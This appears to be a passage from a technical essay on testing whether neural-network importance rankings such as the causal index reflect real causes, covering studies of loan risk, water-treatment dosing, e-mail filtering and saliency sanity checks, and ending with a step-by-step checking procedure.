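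*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses the Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause to explain single predictions in this setting. A set of input values causes a prediction if changing them, possibly while holding some other inputs at their actual values, would change the prediction, and if no smaller part of the set meets this condition. The remaining inputs respond to the change according to a causal model.

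In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Removing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so they are a cause. Removing the negative cash flow is not enough on its own, because in the causal model this applicant would then have unsecured exposure. If the exposure is also held at "no", the risk falls below the limit, so the negative cash flow is a second cause.

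Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects US households on food aid for a benefits check. They built the causal model from the programme's regulations. The median number of causes for a flagged household was 23 with the causal model and 50 when they treated the inputs as independent. Of the causes found under independence, 14.9 per cent were spurious according to the causal model. Even 23 causes are a lot for a caseworker to read, and they explain why the network flagged the household, not the error in its benefits. The method also requires someone to supply a causal model in which every variable is either true or false.

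CENNET, described by Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025) in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, is meant to learn the causal structure from the data. For each unit in the last hidden layer, it searches for the inputs directly connected to that unit. It keeps an input if the input's correlation with the unit remains whichever other inputs are accounted for. Suppose rain raises both the turbidity and the flow of a river, and a unit responds only to turbidity. Flow also correlates with the unit, but the correlation disappears among days with equal turbidity, so CENNET drops flow. It then scores the remaining inputs and their combinations by how strongly they predict each unit's value and how much that unit contributes to the output.

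Isozaki and colleagues tested CENNET on data from four expert-built models in which the direct causes were known. It ranked those causes better than four other methods did in seven of ten settings. In one weather setting, CENNET gave the causes an average rank of 1.4, compared with 7.7 for the best other method, but in one medical setting it gave them an average rank of 28, compared with 7.

This is useful evidence that removing indirect correlations can help, but only when the data contain enough information to separate the inputs. Controlling for either of the two identical sensors makes the other's correlation vanish, so the test cannot show which to keep. Isozaki and colleagues acknowledge that a direct connection may come from a hidden common cause. In the plant, for example, CENNET could not correct for raw turbidity if nobody had recorded it.

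### Assumptions that permit a causal reading

Fisher and colleagues give conditions under which model reliance measures a causal effect. They consider a treatment that each person either receives or does not, and a model that predicts the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. Among people with the same other inputs, treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it (conditional ignorability). Every such group must also include both treated and untreated people (positivity).

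Suppose that half the patients receive a treatment that raises everyone's score by 2, and the unexplained variance is 1. The model reliance is then 1 + 0.25 × (2² + 2²) = 3. It is also 3 if the treatment raises the score by 2 for one half of the patients and lowers it by 2 for the other, provided the inputs distinguish the halves. Even under these assumptions, model reliance measures the size of the effects but not their direction.

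To read a network's causal index as the effect of changing a quantity in a plant, an engineer has to assume more:

- The inputs include every common cause of that quantity and the outcome.
- The quantity varies in the records while the other inputs stay the same.
- None of the other inputs is a consequence of the quantity, or else the engineer wants only its direct effect.
- The network reproduces the slopes of the true relationship as well as its values.
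- The hidden units are about equally steep, so that the index is proportional to those slopes.

The records can show whether the quantity varied enough, and the weights and data show how steep the units are. But establishing that the records include every common cause requires knowledge of the plant or an experiment, however accurately the network predicts past records.

In the dosing example, the engineer could add a small random amount U to each dose the operators choose. If the operators otherwise follow their rule, T = R − U, and comparing T with U gives the correct effect of −1 even if nobody recorded R. But if U varies only a tenth as much as the river, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 doses. Recording R greatly reduces this number, because the engineer can then subtract the river's variation.

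## Checking a ranking against domain knowledge

Few plant operators would allow engineers to deliberately vary a dose 10,000 times, so engineers usually check a causal index by comparing it with what experts already know. The comparison can expose gross errors, such as a wrong sign on a familiar input. It is stronger evidence for the index when the experts' knowledge is independent of the network's training data.

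### Agreement with plant operators

Hitachi's engineers compared extracted rules with rules they had collected from operators. *Method of automated learning* (Enbutsu, Baba and colleagues, 1995) describes a computer that erases duplicate rules and shows contradictory ones to the operator. Rules with unfamiliar conditions most need checking, but they have nothing to duplicate or contradict, so they pass both checks. According to the patent, the final rule base contains only rules the operator judges correct, but it describes the computer displaying rules for a decision only when they are contradictory, so new rules may get the least checking.

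The earlier system of Baba and colleagues asks the operator about new relationships, and asks again if a rejected one keeps recurring. Asking again gives the operator a chance to notice something they overlooked, but it also makes them more likely to accept a false rule eventually. If an operator wrongly accepts a false rule one time in five, and decides afresh each time, the probability that they will have accepted it rises from 20 per cent after one enquiry to 49 per cent after three.

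Neither patent reports how many extracted rules matched the operators' rules, contradicted them or were new. The clearest known relationship is that turbid water needs more flocculant, and plants had already built this into their conventional control formulas. The 1995 patent's sample rule, about water temperature, is only a template with the instruction to "increase (decrease)" the flocculant, depending on the sign of the index.

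Yoda, Waseda and colleagues (1993), in *Development of Operational Knowledge Acquisition Technique*, instead tested the rules by using them to calculate flocculant doses for about 90 days at a water purification plant. They calculated the doses once with the operators' rules alone and once with extracted rules and automatic corrections added. The second set followed the plant's actual doses more closely, especially when turbid water required high doses. The article shows this as curves, without error values, and does not separate the effect of the extracted rules from that of the corrections.

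The result suggests the network learned habits that operators hadn't mentioned in interviews. This is useful because people often cannot describe everything they do. But the comparison used the operators' own doses, which may not have been right for the water.

Yoda and colleagues also tried to detect bulking, a condition in which sewage sludge settles poorly. Over about 40 days, a system using the operators' rules and water-quality data barely changed its estimate of bulking. A system that added extracted rules and measurements from underwater microscope images tracked the onset, severe phase and recovery, in good agreement with notes in the plant's weekly reports. This comparison is more independent because the notes record a condition of the sludge rather than a dose. However, it covers only one episode, and the new system had both new rules and new data. Running the operators' rules with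 the image data would have shown how much the extracted rules contributed.

Chance also produces some agreement. If operators know the direction of five influences and the index has random signs, it will match at least four of the five in 19 per cent of cases and all five in 3 per cent.

### Ten users and their e-mail

Boger and colleagues compared the causal index with people's opinions about their own mail. Ten university users rated 1,524 mailing-list messages, about 152 per user, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each user also received a list of frequent words from several dozen of their messages, added or dropped words if they wished, and rated each word's importance from 0 to 100.

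A separate network for each user learned to predict that user's message ratings from the presence or absence of 425 words. The networks had at most six hidden units. Their predictions correlated with the users' ratings at 0.76 to 0.99, while the best result from earlier filtering methods was 0.79.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the networks would perform on new messages, because the researchers kept no messages for testing. Boger and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the networks had more weights than examples. With six hidden units, a network has 2,556 connection weights for about 152 ratings. Even a linear formula with 425 weights can usually reproduce 152 arbitrary ratings exactly. The researchers also added small random noise to the inputs, which makes this easier by giving every message a distinct pattern. A high correlation would therefore have been possible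 even if the users had rated their mail at random.

The researchers then calculated each word's causal index and correlated the indices above 0.1 with the user's word ratings. The table gives these correlations, followed by the results of a second test.

| User | Correlation between index and word ratings | Mean rating of messages with selected words | Mean rating of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
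| 1 | 0.17 | 3.54 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 3.36 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 5.01 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 3.78 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 2.29 |
| 6 | −0.02 | 4.81 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 5.33 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 4.30 | 3.07 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 4.24 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 5.33 | 4.80 |

The index correlated weakly with the word ratings, although Boger and colleagues conclude that there was no correlation. The average of the ten correlations is 0.15. Nine of them are positive, which would happen in only about one in 100 such studies if positive and negative values were equally likely.

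Leaving out negative indices probably weakened the correlation. If the index and the ratings followed normal distributions with a correlation of 0.3 across all words, the correlation among the words with positive indices would be only about 0.19. The users' scale also has no negative values, so a word that makes a message unwelcome would get the same rating, zero, as one that makes no difference.

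### Were the users wrong?

Boger and colleagues thought the correlations could be low either because the users had misjudged the words or because the index was faulty. To find out which, they randomly chose ten words for each user that had a positive index but an importance rating of zero. For all ten users, messages containing those words had a higher average rating than the user's messages as a whole, by 0.46 to 1.60 points. For user 1, the averages were 3.54 and 2.74. The researchers concluded that users underestimate the importance of some words.

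The test favours the index because the network learned from the same ratings that the researchers used to check the index. A word tends to get a positive index because messages containing it had high ratings. In a linear network whose words occur independently of each other, a word has a positive weight if and only if messages with it have a higher average rating than messages without it.

Random ratings would produce the same pattern. Suppose a user assigns ratings from 1 to 7 at random to 152 messages, and a word occurs in ten of them. If we select only words whose messages have above-average ratings, those messages will average about 0.5 points above the overall mean. For words that occur in five messages, the difference will be about 0.7. The network's selection is less direct, so these figures are only a guide, but several of the reported differences are of this size. The agreement among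 all ten users doesn't rule this out, because the selection pushes every user's result in the same direction.

A plain word count could pass the test just as well, without a network or a causal index. For each word, a program could average the ratings of the messages that contain it and select the words with above-average results, all of which would pass by construction.

Message length could also produce the difference. For example, half the messages might be long, with 20 of the 425 words each and an average rating of 4, while the other half are short, with five of the words each and an average rating of 2. The overall average would be 3, but a word scattered at random among these messages would appear in a long message four times out of five, so the messages containing it would average 3.6. Comparing the selected words with random words of similar frequency would have removed this effect.

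A rating of zero may not have been a judgement, because the user may never have considered the word. The 425 words came from all the users' messages combined, but each user saw only a list drawn from their own messages.

A user's ratings and the index can also disagree when neither is faulty. A word can be central to a user's interests but useless for ranking their mail, because they joined a mailing list on that subject and the word appears in nearly every message. Both the user's high rating and an index near zero would then be right. The network may also have learned accidental patterns, in which case the index could describe the network correctly but the user's interests badly.

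A fairer test would hold back about 50 messages per user. The researchers could train on the rest and choose separate groups of words by causal index, by word count, by the user's own ratings and at random. They could then compare the ratings of the held-back messages that contain words from each group. A word that occurs in ten of 152 messages would appear in only three or four of the 50, so results for individual words would be very noisy. Averaging over ten words for each of ten users would reduce the standard error to roughly 0.1 points, which is small enough to detect differences like those in the table.

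Boger and colleagues suggest asking users to evaluate the words that the index selects. They also propose that the filter warn that it is "not sure" when the words in a message have a low average absolute index, with new words counted as zero. This would catch some unfamiliar messages, but familiar words that do not affect the rating also have an index near zero, so the warning would not distinguish them from new words.

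### When agreement and disagreement both count as success

Researchers in the same tradition cite agreement with known relationships in industrial plants as evidence for the causal index. In the e-mail study, the index conflicted with the users' views, and the researchers decided that the users were wrong. Each conclusion may be reasonable alone, but no result could count against the index if agreement is taken as confirmation and disagreement as a discovery.

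An independent test avoids this circularity. Boger and colleagues recognised the need for one, but the ratings they used had already influenced the indices. Without such a test, disagreement between a ranking and an expert shows only that at least one is wrong or that the two concern different questions.

Recovering known relationships is also limited evidence that an index can find new ones. Experts tend to know the strong, steady influences, which a signed index finds most easily. Unknown influences are more likely to be weak, to reverse direction or to depend on another input.

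False discoveries can be common even if the index detects known and unfamiliar influences equally well. Suppose that ten of 100 unfamiliar inputs matter, and that the index flags nine of them and nine of the other 90. Half of the 18 flagged inputs are then false discoveries, but an engineer who had seen the index find 90 per cent of the known influences might trust them all.

Asking experts whether a rule is plausible is a particularly weak check, because they can often explain either direction. An operator might say that warm water needs less flocculant because particles clump faster, or that it needs more because algae grow in summer. A better check is to show the expert each rule alongside its opposite, in random order, and ask which is right. With ten such pairs, someone who is guessing has only about a 1 per cent chance of choosing the extracted rule nine or more times. This still tests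 whether the expert agrees with the rules, not whether they are true, but it prevents the expert from approving every rule they are shown.

### Tests that need no expert

Researchers can test a method by planting a relationship in the data and checking whether the method finds it. The 2004 simulation in ecology did this with entire data sets, but a small change to real data also works. In the e-mail study, researchers could add one point to the rating of every message that contains a certain word, retrain the network and check whether that word's index rises. They could also plant a relationship that the index is likely to miss, such as adding a point only when exactly one of two common words is present. If each word occurs in half the messages, independently of the other, this relationship gives neither word any effect on average.

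Adding irrelevant inputs also helps to check a ranking. A shuffled copy of a word's column keeps the word's frequency but breaks its connection with the ratings. If equal numbers of real words and shuffled copies are tested, and 60 real words and 50 copies rank as important, most of the 60 are probably noise.

Another test removes the highest-ranked inputs, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy falls on new cases. Without retraining, accuracy might fall merely because the network has never seen incomplete inputs. Sara Hooker and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and found that removing the pixels ranked highest by plain slopes or integrated gradients reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Accuracy fell much more when they removed the pixels ranked highest by some methods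 that average squared slopes over noisy copies of each image.

In 2022, Yao Rong and colleagues reported a flaw in this procedure in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The removed pixels differ from image to image, so the shape of the removed region can reveal what the image contains. Removing the same measurement from every plant record avoids this flaw. But duplicate inputs, such as the two identical sensors, are still a problem, because a network retrained without one can use the other and perform about as well.

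The test would show that the causal index is wrong to rank x1 last in the example network. Take the five cases in which x1 runs from −1 to 1, x2 is 0.5 and x3 is 0. A network retrained without x1 can do no better than give the average output, 0.39, every time, with a typical error of 0.31. Retraining without x2 or x3 does not reduce accuracy, because neither input varies in these cases.

The e-mail study came close to a removal test. Three of the ten networks did not reach the desired accuracy at first, so Boger and colleagues dropped the least relevant words, according to a separate ranking, and retrained. The new networks reached correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This gives some support to the separate ranking, but the correlations again come from the training messages. The researchers also did not try dropping the same number of words at random, which might have helped the training just as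 much.

### Randomised weights and shuffled answers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking an explanation by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network has learned. They tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Plain slopes changed as expected. Guided backpropagation, a modified slope method, produces sharp and convincing pictures, but these hardly changed when the weights in the upper layers were randomized.

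For measures computed from weights, the result often follows from the formula. The version of Garson's measure that cancels the output weights fails at once, because its scores stay exactly the same when those weights are random. The causal index does respond. If the example network's output weights become v1 and v2, its indices are:

- x1: 2(v1 + v2)
- x2: v1 − v2
- x3: 0.5(v1 − v2)

The index of x2 is still twice that of x3, whatever the output weights are, because the weights into the hidden units have not changed and make x2 twice as influential as x3. A ranking that stays partly the same can therefore be correct.

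In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising only the upper layers preserves strong signals from the lower layers, so even a good explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative explanations can score highly on the test. Randomising weights can therefore help to reject a method, but passing the test is not evidence that a ranking is right, since the causal index passes easily and still gives x1 a score of zero.

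Adebayo and colleagues' other test, which resembles the shuffling test for connection weights, trains a new network on randomly assigned answers. It would have been the most useful control in the e-mail study. The researchers could have shuffled each user's ratings among the messages, retrained the network and selected ten words in the same way. If messages containing those words were still rated 0.8 points above average, user 1's difference of 0.80 would mean nothing.

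### Experts in the training data

Researchers can build domain knowledge into a model before they compare the model with that knowledge. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025), Juan Pinto and Luc Paquette trained a network to detect students who "game the system" by exploiting a tutoring program's hints and feedback instead of learning. They restricted the network to make its parameters readable, then compared the patterns it had learned with patterns that human experts had identified.

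A list that experts wrote beforehand is a much better standard than their reaction to the finished results. But if the same experts labelled the training cases by deciding which students were gaming, a match shows that the network recovered their criteria, not that the criteria are correct. The flocculant networks have the same limitation, since operators supplied both the doses and the rules for comparison.

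Hitachi's 2023 dosing model goes further and builds in the known link between turbidity and dose. Doing so is sensible when the knowledge is reliable and records are few, but the model's agreement with that knowledge is then no longer a finding. If a designer forces all the path products from turbidity to the dose to be positive, the causal index of turbidity will be positive whatever the records contain. Domain knowledge can therefore test the model only on relationships that the designer left free.

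Comparing the accuracy of the restricted model with that of a free one can be a misleading check on the built-in knowledge. In the earlier dosing example, the network that predicted every record perfectly treated flocculant as making the water cloudier. Forbidding that relationship would make the predictions worse, even though the restriction is true.

### A checking procedure

The following order puts the inexpensive tests first and keeps the experts' expectations from adapting to the results.

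1. Before calculating any indices, ask experts to write down which inputs should matter, in which direction and under what conditions. Record whether their decisions also supplied the training data or shaped the model.
2. Measure the network's accuracy on records it has not seen. If it predicts no better than a simple average, stop, because its ranking describes a network that has learned nothing useful.
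3. Retrain from different starting weights, and set aside relationships that do not recur.
4. Shuffle the true answers, retrain and repeat the whole analysis. Keep only relationships clearly stronger than those from the shuffled data.
5. Change the low-ranked inputs one at a time, over their realistic ranges and under several conditions. This catches influences that cancel in the index.
6. Remove groups of high-ranked, low-ranked and randomly chosen inputs, retrain each time and compare the accuracy on unseen records. Remove near-duplicates together.
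7. Compare the surviving relationships with the experts' written expectations. Where they had none, show them each rule alongside its opposite.
8. Test contradictions and new relationships on fresh records, or in a small experiment if the rule will guide action. Choose the test and the result that would count as failure before looking at the data.
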